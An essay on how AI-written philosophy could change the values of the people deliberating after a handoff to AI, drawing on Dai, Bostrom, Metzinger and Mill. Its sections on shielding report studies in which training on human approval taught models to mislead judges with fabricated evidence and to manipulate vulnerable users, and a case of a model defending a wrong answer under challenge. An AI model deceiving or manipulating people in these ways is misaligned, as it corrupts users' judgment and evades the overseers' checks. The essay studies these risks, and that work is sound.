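# Ideas that irreversibly change the people who deliberate about them

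## How an idea can change the person weighing it

Plans for living with very capable AI often have two stages. In the near term, AI systems take over research and decisions that people can no longer manage quickly or well enough. People postpone the largest questions, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the rest of the universe, until they have had time to think about them. Postponement keeps the options open, but people who think about such questions for years, with AI systems supplying many of the arguments, may end up with different values. Usually that is the point of thinking. Sometimes, though, the change could be a mistake that they can no longer recognize, and they would then make the postponed decisions based on those mistaken values.

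### Handoff, deliberation and open options

Handoff is the transfer of research or important decisions from people to AI systems. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds, either of which can happen without the other. In a trust-handoff, AI systems gain the power to seriously harm their users, who rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, AI systems make the decisions, either outright or because the humans with formal authority approve whatever the systems recommend. Kokotajlo compares the second situation to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

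Deliberation is the thinking by which a person or group works out what to value or do. The deliberator may be one person, an oversight committee, or perhaps all of humanity. Deliberation includes learning facts, hearing objections, arguing with friends and slowly revising one's ideas about what good reasoning looks like. After a handoff, much of this information and argument would come from or through AI systems. In an imagined exchange in the 2026 essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an AI asks someone to choose between two options. After they choose, the AI says they can lock the choice in now but would probably, on reflection, want to read a certain essay first. The person asks how reading it would affect their "manipulation factor", a fictional official score. It would rise from 14.61 to 14.63, against a limit of 50, and the person asks to see the essay.

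Option preservation means acting so that no major choice about the future closes before people have reflected on it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, states this aim clearly. It describes AI systems doing virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and setting strategy, while humans keep control of long-run decisions that depend on values. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends a related ideal called "viatopia", a society well placed to reach an excellent future whatever that future turns out to be. One version would be the long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out its values before acting on them at scale. The essay compares viatopia to the position of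 a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

An education keeps a teenager's career options open, but it also changes the teenager. By the end, some of the careers still available no longer appeal, and others appeal for reasons the teenager could not have followed at fifteen. Parents accept this because they broadly trust schools. AI-written philosophy can change its readers in a similar way, but the grounds for trusting it are much less settled.

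Making the handoff reversible would not close the gap, because authority could return to people who had changed since they gave it up. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes reasons why AI systems might return decisions to humans, for instance because the handoff had been a mistake by human standards. A Forethought podcast discusses whether people should keep the ability to take back control or bind themselves in advance not to. Both discussions concern who holds authority, rather than how those people might change.

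### Four kinds of idea

A conceptual discovery can change what a value is about. Suppose that a human mind can be copied exactly, and that Maria falls asleep in one body and wakes up in two, each with the same memories of her childhood and her promises. Until then, "the same person" had covered several things that always went together: one body, one run of memories, one bearer of debts, and one future to look forward to or dread. After the copying, they no longer do. If one Maria dies an hour later, the ordinary concept doesn't settle whether Maria has survived, because nobody had needed it to. People who placed great value on their own survival now have to decide what they had been valuing. Some will decide that any continuing copy is enough, and will find deleting a spare copy much less horrifying. Others may conclude that survival never mattered in the way they thought. The principle of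 one person, one vote becomes similarly unclear once one voter can become a million. None of these people need to have made a factual mistake, and once they see that the old concept combined separate things, it will look confused to them and returning to it will seem silly.

The philosopher Metzinger (2017) describes an extreme case of moral discovery in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*. He imagines a superintelligence that fully respects human interests and that people accept as an authority on both ethics and facts. It studies conscious life on Earth and finds far more suffering and frustrated desire than creatures could ever discover in themselves. It also finds that suffering, unlike joy, carries an urgent demand for change. People already feel that helping someone in pain matters more than making a contented person happier, so the machine infers that they implicitly rank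 reducing suffering above promoting happiness. Since beings who never exist cannot suffer, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. This is a form of anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad. Anti-natalists usually recommend that people stop having children, without killing anyone already alive.

The machine also attributes disagreement to what Metzinger calls "existence bias", an evolved human readiness to do almost anything to go on existing, whether or not it serves us. Accepting this explanation could change a deliberator more than any other step in the argument. Their strongest evidence against the conclusion is probably their sense that life is worth having, and they would now have to discount it. They also can't appeal to an independent moral truth, at least on Metzinger's account, because he denies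 that there are any moral facts and has the machine work out what follows from values people already hold.

Metzinger assigns the scenario no probability and offers it as a tool for thought. He grants that its empirical premise may be false, or that meditation or new neurotechnology could make it false. He also expects that the large majority of people could never accept the conclusion and that humanity would go to war with the machine. That is some reason to doubt that a moral argument could persuade a whole population, but it is less reassuring about a small committee whose members were chosen because they take arguments seriously. The setting is also close to the one in handoff plans, since Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, describes the machine as built to help people with ethical deliberation.

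Self-knowledge can also change a person, on a smaller scale. A woman has campaigned for a cause for ten years and believes she loves it for its own sake. Then she learns, from good evidence, that her devotion began as a wish to impress a friend and has depended on that wish ever since, and she drops the cause. She may have corrected an error, as many people would say, but the origin of a value does not show that the value is mistaken. Almost any attachment has an origin that sounds unflattering when spelled out. People love their home towns, for example, because they happened to grow up there. An AI system with enough data about her could produce a true and deflating history of each of her commitments, or of only those that interfered with someone else's plans.

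Finally, an argument can be wrong even if no reader can refute it. For example, a forty-page argument that nobody has obligations to future generations might seem sound at every step. But the meaning of "harm" might shift slightly between page 12 and page 31, and no human could hold enough of the argument in mind to notice. A reader who can't find the hidden division by zero in a trick proof that 1 equals 2 still knows the proof is wrong, because she knows the conclusion is false. Philosophical conclusions can seldom be checked this way. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, says the biggest part of the challenge of getting AI systems to do philosophy well is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. This also makes it hard for readers to judge the philosophy that AI systems write.

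An AI system can persuade people of something false without trying to deceive them. If a user asks for the most convincing case for some view, a helpful system looks for convincing arguments, and it may find false ones that are more convincing than the true ones. Kokotajlo describes an oversight committee that has the formal power to overrule a superintelligent system. Whenever the members objected in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. In that scenario the system really is wiser than the committee, but the minutes of the meetings would look the same if it had been wrong and the members had been unable to refute it.

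### When a change is hard to reverse

In a simple model, a deliberator consists of beliefs *B*, values *V*, and standards *S* for judging proposed changes to her beliefs and values. The standards include which evidence she trusts, how much weight she gives to intuitions about particular cases, and whose disagreement makes her reconsider. Encountering an idea moves her from (*B*, *V*, *S*) to a new state.

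Suppose first that only *B* changes. She reads that a charity's programme works, and believes it. A better trial later finds no effect. By her standards she should trust the better trial, so she returns to her old view. She can also review a change in *V* alone. She comes to care about insects, but a year later finds that she cannot defend this to anyone she respects. She still thinks that counts against a view, so she gives it up.

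Now suppose that the idea also changes her standards, *S*. She becomes convinced that intuitions about particular cases are leftovers from evolution and that only simple general principles deserve any weight. Her values change to match, from *V* to *V*′. When she later asks whether this change was right, she judges it by her new standards, *S*′. She may still feel the discomfort that would once have warned her, but she now dismisses it as an evolutionary leftover. Her change of values is self-endorsing, meaning that she approves of it because the idea also changed the standards by which she judges it. The change is irreversible if her own later reflection would not correct it even if it was a mistake.

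The last few words of that definition are important because many excellent changes also last. Someone who comes to see slavery as an abomination does not normally reason her way back to her old view, and her standards have changed too, since she now counts the testimony of enslaved people as evidence. So we cannot tell whether a change was an error from its persistence or from the changed person's approval of it. We need to know whether she would have found the error had there been one. Telling the two situations apart requires some test of legitimate change, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

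The model simplifies how people think. People's standards aren't separate from the rest of their thinking, and an idea seldom replaces all of them at once. The woman who has given up on intuitions may still care about consistency, and may discover that her simple principles contradict each other. How irreversible a change is therefore depends on how many of the old standards survive and whether any of them is relevant to the mistake.

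Three separate obstacles can keep a person whom an idea has changed from changing back. One is that she cannot unlearn the idea. Exposure, by reading or hearing an argument, takes minutes, and no comparable act removes its effects. How far people can set aside something they already know is an empirical question. This obstacle can exist even when the person's values haven't changed. For example, someone who has learned something ugly about a dead parent may badly want not to know it.

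Another obstacle is that Maria does not want to go back, even though it may be physically possible. If her mind can be copied, a clinic could keep a copy from before she read the forty pages and restore it on request. But after reading them, she will not make the request, because she would see it as destroying an insight and replacing herself with someone more ignorant, and she might be right.

The remaining obstacle is that nobody unchanged is left to object. A convert to a small sect often has a relative who did not join, remembers what the convert used to care about, and keeps calling. The convert can dismiss her objections, but she still makes them, and other people can hear both sides. If the same argument changes every member of a committee in the same week, no member is left to object in this way. The same holds for a whole society when an argument reaches everyone at once. This obstacle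 would matter even if individual changes of mind were fairly easy to undo, because people with no reason to doubt a change have little reason to try to undo it.

### Dangerous to know, or dangerous to use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined many of the related risks in *Information Hazards* (2011), before the present debate over handoff. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by how the information is transmitted and partly by its effects, and several of his types fit the cases above.

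The copying of minds belongs with what Bostrom calls neuropsychological hazards. He observes that new information can lead people to form new concepts and can shift the boundaries of old ones, sometimes for the worse. The woman who learns why she joined her cause faces a de-biasing hazard, the loss of a useful bias. Bostrom's examples include inventors and young academics whose inflated hopes benefit everyone else. If the woman loses a general capacity for enthusiasm, the case comes closer to a mindset hazard, for which he cites Nietzsche's warning that too much history can sap the zest for life. Where innocence is part of what makes someone's life good, knowledge directly makes that life worse, whatever they go on to do. Bostrom calls this a belief-constituted value hazard.

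Metzinger's machine comes closest to what Bostrom calls an ideological hazard, in which information misleads someone by interacting with false or incomplete beliefs. In Bostrom's example, Bob is committed to doing whatever a certain scripture commands, and then learns, correctly, that it commands people to drink sea water. Similarly, every finding about animal and human suffering could be accurate, and the conclusion could still be wrong because of a mistaken view about how to weigh suffering against joy. Studying philosophy does not reliably protect people from such errors. Bostrom notes, in discussing biasing hazards, that knowledge of human biases and critical philosophy can lead unwary people further into error by giving them clever replies to every objection.

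Bostrom's typology doesn't cover the wrong but irrefutable argument, because he deliberately sets false information aside. He says that many of the ways false information does harm are obvious, as when people believe a carcinogenic drug is safe. An error that no reader can detect is a less obvious case. The typology also leaves open whose standards determine whether a change counts as harm. Bob, in hospital, would presumably agree that things had gone badly, but a person whose standards have changed along with her values may report that nothing bad has happened.

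These ideas differ from knowledge that is dangerous because of what it lets people build. Bostrom's data hazards include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and his development hazards cover progress in whole fields that puts destructive capabilities within reach. As a rough test, suppose that everyone who learned a fact kept the values they had before. The pathogen's sequence would be as dangerous as ever, because some people already want to use it. If instead nobody could build anything with what they learned, the sequence would be harmless, but Metzinger's argument would still have its whole effect on the person who accepted it. Locks on laboratories and controls on materials therefore help only against the danger of what people might build. One discovery can pose both dangers. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime work on the atomic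 bomb, said afterwards that the physicists had known sin, and that this was "a knowledge which they cannot lose".

### Four views on protection

Bostrom left open whether societies should become more selective about which knowledge they promote or keep inquiry free despite the harm it can do. People disagree in a similar way about handoff, on which there are four competing views.

People who favour shielding think deliberators should avoid AI-written philosophy, at least until people understand philosophical reasoning well enough to catch its errors. Defenders of open exposure would let every argument through, because people can answer only the arguments they have met, and whoever filters arguments gains power over the conclusion. A third camp would leave the content free but protect the conditions of deliberation, such as its pace and its independence from interested parties. *Three thoughts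 on civilisational handoff* leans towards this view, since it calls for AI systems to secure human deliberation against superpersuasion, meaning persuasion far beyond human skill. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a fourth view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, that AI systems should do the moral reflection themselves once they have proved aligned, coherent and well tested, because they are more likely than people to get the answers right.

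## The case for shielding deliberators from AI-written philosophy

People who favour shielding worry that even an AI that sincerely tries to help its users could damage their values. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the computer scientist Wei Dai described the problem of stopping aligned AI systems from corrupting human values by accident, and the separate problem of defending those values against AI systems that attack them on purpose. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, is concerned mainly with AI takeover, but adds that persuasion could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through a better process of reflection.

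### How a sincere search finds weak points

Dai's argument begins with two ways in which machine-learning systems fail. One is distributional shift, where the inputs a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on. For example, a program might learn to recognise animals from a million photographs taken mostly in daylight. It will do well on new photographs of the same sort, but it may fail on photographs from a snowstorm at night because its training did not determine how it should respond to them.

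An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system fail. For instance, an attacker takes a picture of a cat that an image-recognition program labels correctly and tries thousands of tiny changes to the pixels, keeping the ones that move the program closest to a wrong answer. Eventually the program labels the picture a lorry, with high confidence, although a person still sees the same cat. The attacker has to search for these changes, because random specks of dust on the picture would almost never have this effect.

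Dai thinks human values probably have both weaknesses. On this account, a person's values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and produce more or less random judgments outside it. Dai later suggested that this happens because our values apply to our mental models of the world rather than to the world itself, so we cannot evaluate a situation at all if it is too strange for us to model. Maria's two bodies are strange in this way. A participant in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether anyone has yet discovered what "good" means, similarly claims that moral intuitions and whole moral systems both fail massively outside regular experience.

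AI systems could take people out of the familiar region by giving them a great deal of power very quickly, or by inventing pleasures that are irresistible to some part of human motivation. Dai grants that new technology would do some of this without AI, though more slowly. The more distinctive danger comes when people ask an AI system to work out what they most want. The system has to propose possibilities and see which ones people endorse most strongly, which closely resembles the attacker's search for a picture that the program will mislabel.

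Suppose a system describes 10,000 possible futures to a woman, and she scores each out of 100. For 9,990 of them, her score is close to the one she would give after living there. She misjudges the other ten, giving each a 99 even though she would find life there empty. The best of the 9,990 scores 95. Her judgement is reliable 99.9% of the time, yet a system that recommends the highest-scoring future will recommend an empty one. A system that described only 50 futures would probably have included none of the ten she misjudges.

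The same reasoning explains how a helpful system can offer a false argument that is more convincing than the true ones. Picking the most convincing of many drafts selects for soundness, but also for flaws the reader can't see.

A commenter on Dai's essay said that a superintelligent system would foresee the problem and avoid it. Dai replied that some people may not care whether their values become corrupted, and that on some designs their AI systems wouldn't care either. Even a system that does care faces a difficult choice. When its user's values don't settle a decision, it can ask her, but then it must explain the decision, and the explanation may change her. If it doesn't ask, it may be unable to act, or may restrict itself to options that merely seem safe and are often poor. A system that took fewer precautions might corrupt her values even while trying hard not to.

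### Attack is easier to specify than defence

Dai's other problem is deliberate manipulation. When many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to shift other people's values in the owner's favour, even if everyone else loses more than the owner gains.

Dai thinks it is easier to train AI to manipulate people's values than to protect them. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to act on them, and machine learning works well when success is easy to check. A defender wants a system that blocks manipulation and lets useful information through, but nobody knows how to define the difference precisely enough to train for it. Dai mentions one defence that doesn't need such a definition, which is to cut off all outside contact, including contact with other humans, who might be repeating what some AI system told them. Dai rejects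 this as very harmful to a person's own moral development.

Some sceptics deny that persuasion is easy to train. They argue that developers can't improve it steadily, as they can with mathematics, because they have no scalable way to measure how persuasive an answer was. This is a fair objection to the word "easy", since changes of mind take time and people misreport them. But developers can use proxies that are easier to measure, such as a model's predictions of what people will approve of. AI systems have also become persuasive, whatever the training method. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that they were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

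People who are unsure of their values are also harder to protect than people with simple values. Imagine one man who is certain that only the glory of his god is worth pursuing, and another who thinks several moral theories might be right and wants to learn more. The first man can tell his AI to block every message that might change his values, because he thinks he has nothing left to learn. The second has to let arguments in if he wants to learn, and some of them will come from the first man's AI. So the people best suited to a long reflection are also the easiest to attack during one. Dai adds that even if AI systems learned to settle conflicts by merging, the terms would probably reflect the balance of power beforehand, so people who were unsure would still be at a disadvantage.

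This asymmetry is also an argument against shielding. If open-minded people shield themselves completely, they become more like the first man, keeping whatever values they happened to hold when the shielding began. People who favour shielding therefore usually present it as temporary.

### What philosophers' approval rewards

The arguments so far are about how people use an AI system. Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, adds one about how developers would build it. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dickens imagines a developer who wants to make an AI better at philosophy. The obvious method is to have the AI write arguments, ask professional philosophers to grade them, and train it on the grades. But this trains the AI to write arguments that seem good to philosophers, and in moral philosophy nobody has an answer key that would show how often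 such arguments are correct.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes something close to this method, called the escalating ladder. Philosophers grade a first generation of AI systems, which become somewhat better than their graders, and each generation then grades the next. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. This is plausible, since many philosophers who could not have written Derek Parfit's books can see how good they are. Graders would also score the skill of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. But great philosophy is easier to recognise in books whose author was trying to get things right than in texts that training has shaped to earn high marks. If the philosophers reward some attractive fault, the systems they grade may go on rewarding it in later generations. Bentham's Bulldog concedes a related point, that rising skill could lead in several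 directions without ever converging on the truth.

There is evidence that training on approval can go wrong like this even where correct answers exist. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a language model to give answers that people rate highly. In their main task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice in writing. Thirty-five paid readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage. In a second task, programming students had ten minutes to judge code. The researchers compared each model before and after training.

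Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward came from a model of human judgements on this task. It rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a more general reward, derived from ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. From the readers' comments, Wen and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments around subtle causal fallacies, although nobody had told them to mislead. The researchers also tried a method of detecting deception by reading a model's internal states. It had detected deliberately planted deception almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on this unplanned kind.

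The models were small by present standards, and the readers had only three minutes. A committee of philosophers would take weeks and would probably catch many of the fallacies that a hurried reader missed. But the readers could look up the answer in the passage, whereas philosophers have no text that settles whether future people have a claim on us. The experiment shows that approval and correctness can diverge under ordinary training, but not how far they would diverge in philosophy.

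For *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on feedback from simulated users. They warn that such training gives a system an incentive to manipulate people into positive ratings, and that some users may be especially vulnerable. This suggests that a system could learn which member of a deliberating committee is swayed by a given style of argument, and manipulate that person without noticeably manipulating the others.

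Dickens sketches a remedy in which developers keep training on human feedback but penalise the system whenever a person approves of a provably wrong answer, to discourage it from convincing people of falsehoods. This can only work directly on questions with provable answers, so a general tendency not to persuade people of errors would have to carry over to ethics. Bad behaviour can carry over in this way. As Dickens notes, models tuned to behave badly in one narrow respect often start behaving badly in many others.

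Dickens doubts the sketch would work, for the same reasons that reinforcement learning probably can't prevent misalignment in general, and isn't sure whether it would raise or lower the overall risk. A system might also learn just to look unpersuasive when the answer can be checked. Dickens still thinks some training method, if not this one, ought to make AI systems good at being correct and bad at persuading people of errors.

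### Why careful readers may still accept mostly bad arguments

Good readers reject nearly all bad arguments. But if bad arguments are much more common than good ones, a substantial share of the arguments these readers accept may still be bad.

Suppose that AI systems produce 1,000 arguments for surprising moral conclusions, and that 10 of them are sound, meaning that their premises are true and their conclusions follow. Careful readers accept 60% of the sound arguments and only 1% of the unsound ones. They accept 6 sound arguments. They also accept 1% of 990 unsound ones, or about 10. Of the 16 or so arguments they accept, some 62% are unsound, even though the readers judged 99% of the bad arguments correctly. In general, if *p* is the share of arguments that are sound, *t* the rate at which readers accept sound ones and *f* the rate at which they accept unsound ones, the unsound share of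 what they accept is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*].

All the numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If readers accepted 10% of unsound arguments instead of 1%, about 94% of the arguments they accepted would be unsound. If they still accepted 1%, but 100 of the 1,000 arguments were sound, the figure would be 13%. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the share of false conclusions would be somewhat lower than these percentages.

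Nobody has measured what share of AI-written moral arguments is sound, but there is reason to expect a low share on contested questions. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so if a system writes equally many arguments for each of ten incompatible theories, at most a tenth of the arguments can be sound. Authors who try to find the truth and discard what fails will do better than this, but a system that writes whatever its users request may not.

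A reader can also learn something about *p* from who wrote the text. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions partly for this reason, as Daily Nous reported in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). Knowing that an expert human wrote a text is evidence that its view deserves attention, and Schwitzgebel says this would hold even if an AI had produced exactly the same words. He also asks how far he should let an author's habits of thought and hidden presuppositions "slip gently into my brain". A reader could absorb some of these presuppositions even while rejecting the argument's conclusion.

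Schwitzgebel does not oppose all use of language models in philosophical writing, and his reasoning depends on experts thinking better than the models do. Some of the philosophers who replied to him disputed that premise. If AI systems become the more reliable authors, the same reasoning would favor AI-written texts. Volume would still matter, though, and Patrick Lin, another philosopher in that discussion, worries that people with AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. In the example, a hundredfold increase in the number of arguments leaves the proportions unchanged but raises the number of unsound arguments that readers accept from about 10 to 990. The proportion is what matters if readers can correct their mistakes later, but the number also matters if a single mistake could change the standards they would use to correct it.

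How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes. If they judge independently, 3.6 of the sound arguments and only 0.1 of the unsound ones get past both, so nearly everything they accept is sound. But if the unsound arguments exploit a weakness that human readers share, the second reader accepts all 9.9 that fooled the first while still rejecting 40% of the remaining sound ones, and the unsound share rises to 73%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in the 2018 discussion that adversarial images made for one neural network tend to fool networks of other designs, so combining several of them mostly doesn't help. Human readers share a biology, but they start from different moral views, and someone who dislikes the conclusion will look harder for the mistake. The case for shielding probably depends more on how much readers' errors overlap than on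 how careful any one reader is.

A reader who accepts the example's figures seems to have a simple response to an argument that convinces her, which is to remember that it has only a 38% chance of being sound and decline to act on it. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, describes this general situation as undercutting defeat. The reader has learned nothing that counts directly against the conclusion, only that being convinced is weak evidence for it. The paper argues that if AI systems become far more persuasive than they are truthful, people will lose much of their warrant for any belief they formed through argument.

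People who favour shielding doubt that readers can reliably hold back in this way. If they could, shielding would be unnecessary, because they could read anything and discount it. The discount is easy to apply to arguments in general, but when a particular argument seems to prove its point, readers don't feel that it is only 38% likely to be sound. And if the argument is about how to weigh evidence, accepting it may remove their reason for discounting it. The discount also applies equally to the 6 sound arguments, so a reader who follows it strictly learns nothing from them.

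### The replies of 2018

Shah's main objection to Dai was that people can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge. An image classifier cannot notice that a picture is odd, whereas a person about to accept a monstrous conclusion can stop and think. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but he did not think this was obviously true of explicit reasoning.

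Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning act as a real safety mechanism by checking each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or one can feel so certain that it overrides the other. People who notice their confusion may still not know what it would be safe to do. Dai thought explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly company, but that it could be wrong very often before then, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would get there. The mechanism protects people fairly well from other people, with exceptions such as Nazism and cults, but Dai doubted that it would withstand a much stronger search for weaknesses.

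In a later study described by MIT Sloan, consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the more strongly its replies defended the original answer, even when that answer was wrong. A deliberator who doubts an argument is therefore less protected if she can only question the system that wrote it. A colleague, or a system that didn't write the argument, would be a better check.

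Shah came to agree, on balance, that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist. But he pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the environment in which humans evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on. This is a good point, and Dai did not answer it in the thread. People can reason about quantum mechanics, for example, though nothing in their evolutionary past prepared them for it. In physics and engineering, however, experiments and collapsing bridges exposed bad reasoning, which is part of why the reasoning that survived deserves trust. Ethics has had fewer such tests. The success of explicit reasoning elsewhere is therefore stronger evidence that people can reason about strange subjects than that they can do so without correction from outside.

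Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on intent alignment (building AI that tries to do what its users want), asked what the analogy contributed. He said that everyone already accepts that some inputs make people behave badly by standards they would endorse, and that the remedies for flawed classifiers are unlikely to suit people. Dai replied that the analogy had made the problem seem larger. Dai had previously thought of human failures as something like rare software bugs, but now thought it more likely that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations and badly outside it. If so, people should trust themselves much less in unfamiliar situations.

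The analogy can't show which picture is right, because classifiers and people differ in so many ways. Christiano's concessions are more useful to the case for shielding. He agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, and much harder than manipulating someone's values. He described his remaining disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative, about which problems were most important and most open to progress. Shah suggested that researchers who improve safety step by step could leave this problem for later. That position was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now, when AI systems already write philosophy for people who have decisions to make.

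Another participant objected to the idea that values can malfunction. A classifier that calls a cat a lorry is wrong because the picture shows a cat, but it is unclear what a person's values could be wrong about if they are themselves the standard. Dai had no complete answer, but thought that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values learned in childhood about familiar situations, or backed by a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and random verdicts about alien situations resemble the latter. People who believe in no moral truth can accept this if they grant that a person can be mistaken about what her own values imply, as the woman was when she gave 99 to an empty world.

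A last objection is that the problem has no solution if nobody can ever identify the situations in which human values misfire, and that people are already immune if they can identify them. But someone may identify an error only ten years after acting on it, or other people may see it at once, like the convert's relative who never joined the sect. Shielding is an attempt to keep some people able to see such errors, as the relative could.

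### How much a shield would cover

Dai does not recommend that people avoid AI-written philosophy, and hopes that AI systems could one day support human philosophical reasoning, once researchers understand what makes such reasoning correct. Shielding would keep AI-written philosophy from the people whose judgement is supposed to be final. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, so shielding can't mean keeping these systems out of philosophy altogether.

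Those people are already the intended readers of AI-written philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to provide "philosophy on demand" quickly enough to inform consequential decisions. It currently covers philosophical questions about AI research. The system records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim can also face objections. For arguments in formal notation, it uses Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

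A design like this would catch some of the errors that most worry people who favour shielding. One example is the forty-page argument discussed earlier, in which "harm" changes its meaning between page 12 and page 31. To state it in Lean, someone would have to give "harm" one definition or two, and if they gave it two, the proof would fail at the step that treats them as the same. But Lean can't check whether the premises are true, or whether the formal definition of harm captures what people care about.

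A moderate version of shielding could let through only arguments whose every step a program has checked. Dickens, in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, recommends proofs as a part of moral philosophy where AI could help, but warns that training AI to be better at philosophy in general may make it better at persuading people of mistaken views. The proofs Dickens has in mind start from several principles that all seem reasonable and derive a conclusion that most people find hard to accept. A reader of such a proof learns that she must either accept the conclusion or give up one of the principles, but not which one to give up. Under a moderate shield, she would receive the proof without an AI-written essay recommending which principle to abandon.

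## The case for open exposure to every argument

Defenders of open exposure think the purpose of deliberation is to be changed by arguments. People postpone questions about values because they suspect their present values are partly wrong. If everyone were certain to finish a long reflection with the values they started with, they could still learn facts and make better plans, but would make no progress on the questions about values. A filter that keeps out arguments likely to change people would keep out the arguments they had set aside time to hear.

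### Mill on silencing an opinion

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of this view in 1859, in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He argued that silencing a true opinion denies people the chance to correct an error, while silencing a false one denies them the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from defending it. Mill thought that most often the silenced opinion and the accepted one each contain part of the truth, and only open conflict brings the parts together. He wrote that "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility" because whoever silences an opinion decides the matter for everyone else.

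People who favour shielding can reply that they only think an AI-written argument is dangerous to read, and don't claim to know that it is false. Some of Mill's contemporaries similarly defended certain beliefs as useful to society. Mill answered that an opinion's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth, so a censor who judges usefulness has to be just as infallible as one who judges truth. Someone screening AI-written philosophy faces the same difficulty. To know whether an argument against obligations to future people would corrupt its readers, the screener has to know whether it is sound, because a sound argument would correct them. A screener who relies only on the general rate of bad arguments avoids this difficulty, but blocks sound arguments too.

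Mill also considered the objection that governments often act on fallible judgement, as when they levy taxes or go to war. He replied that acting on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent such attempts. A committee that refused to read the case against its values could not claim that those values had survived criticism.

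Mill argued that beliefs also weaken when they are protected from challenge. People who never have to defend a belief forget the reasons for it, and eventually what it means. Discussion can seldom be shut out entirely, so such a belief gives way to the first plausible objection that gets through. If he is right, partial protection may be worse than none. But he was generalising from the history of creeds, and the objections he had in mind came from other people. Practice in answering those may not prepare anyone for the most persuasive of 10,000 machine-written drafts.

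Mill would have found the moderate shield, under which readers receive machine-checked proofs but no AI-written essays, inadequate. He says that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, but in morals and politics three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in explaining away what seems to favour its rivals. A proof that several attractive principles conflict does not do this. Mill also wanted people to hear an opinion from those who believe it and will do their utmost for it. An AI system that argues for whichever side a user names is hardly such a believer, but Mill allowed a substitute. Where an important truth has no opponents, he thought people should imagine some and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could find. AI systems could play that advocate for almost any view, for very little money.

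Mill's main target, though, was people who decide what others may hear. Someone who declines to read an essay may be making a mistake, since Mill thought nobody had ever become wise without listening to opponents, but she silences nobody. His objection therefore applies strongly to a shield that officials impose on a whole population, and much less to one that deliberators choose for themselves.

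Mill's argument also depends on the premise that people can correct their errors through discussion and experience, which some ideas might make false. He thought that on any question that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred can't judge at all, and the hundredth is only comparatively better. He credited the general reasonableness of human opinion to this ability to correct errors, and concluded that we can rely on human judgement only when "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". An idea that changes a reader's standards may take those means away from her. If it does, Mill's own premise is a reason to keep the idea from her, or at least from some of the people who could argue with her afterwards.

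### Reforms that looked like corruption

Athens executed Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young, and Mill thinks the court honestly believed him guilty. Mill's most striking example is Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians even though Mill considered him the gentlest of philosophers and rulers. The emperor believed that shared worship held his society together, and that he had a duty to suppress a new religion that openly aimed to dissolve that bond. Mill challenges anyone who wants to punish opinions to claim to be wiser and better than he was. The challenge applies equally to a panel of conscientious philosophers screening AI-written arguments.

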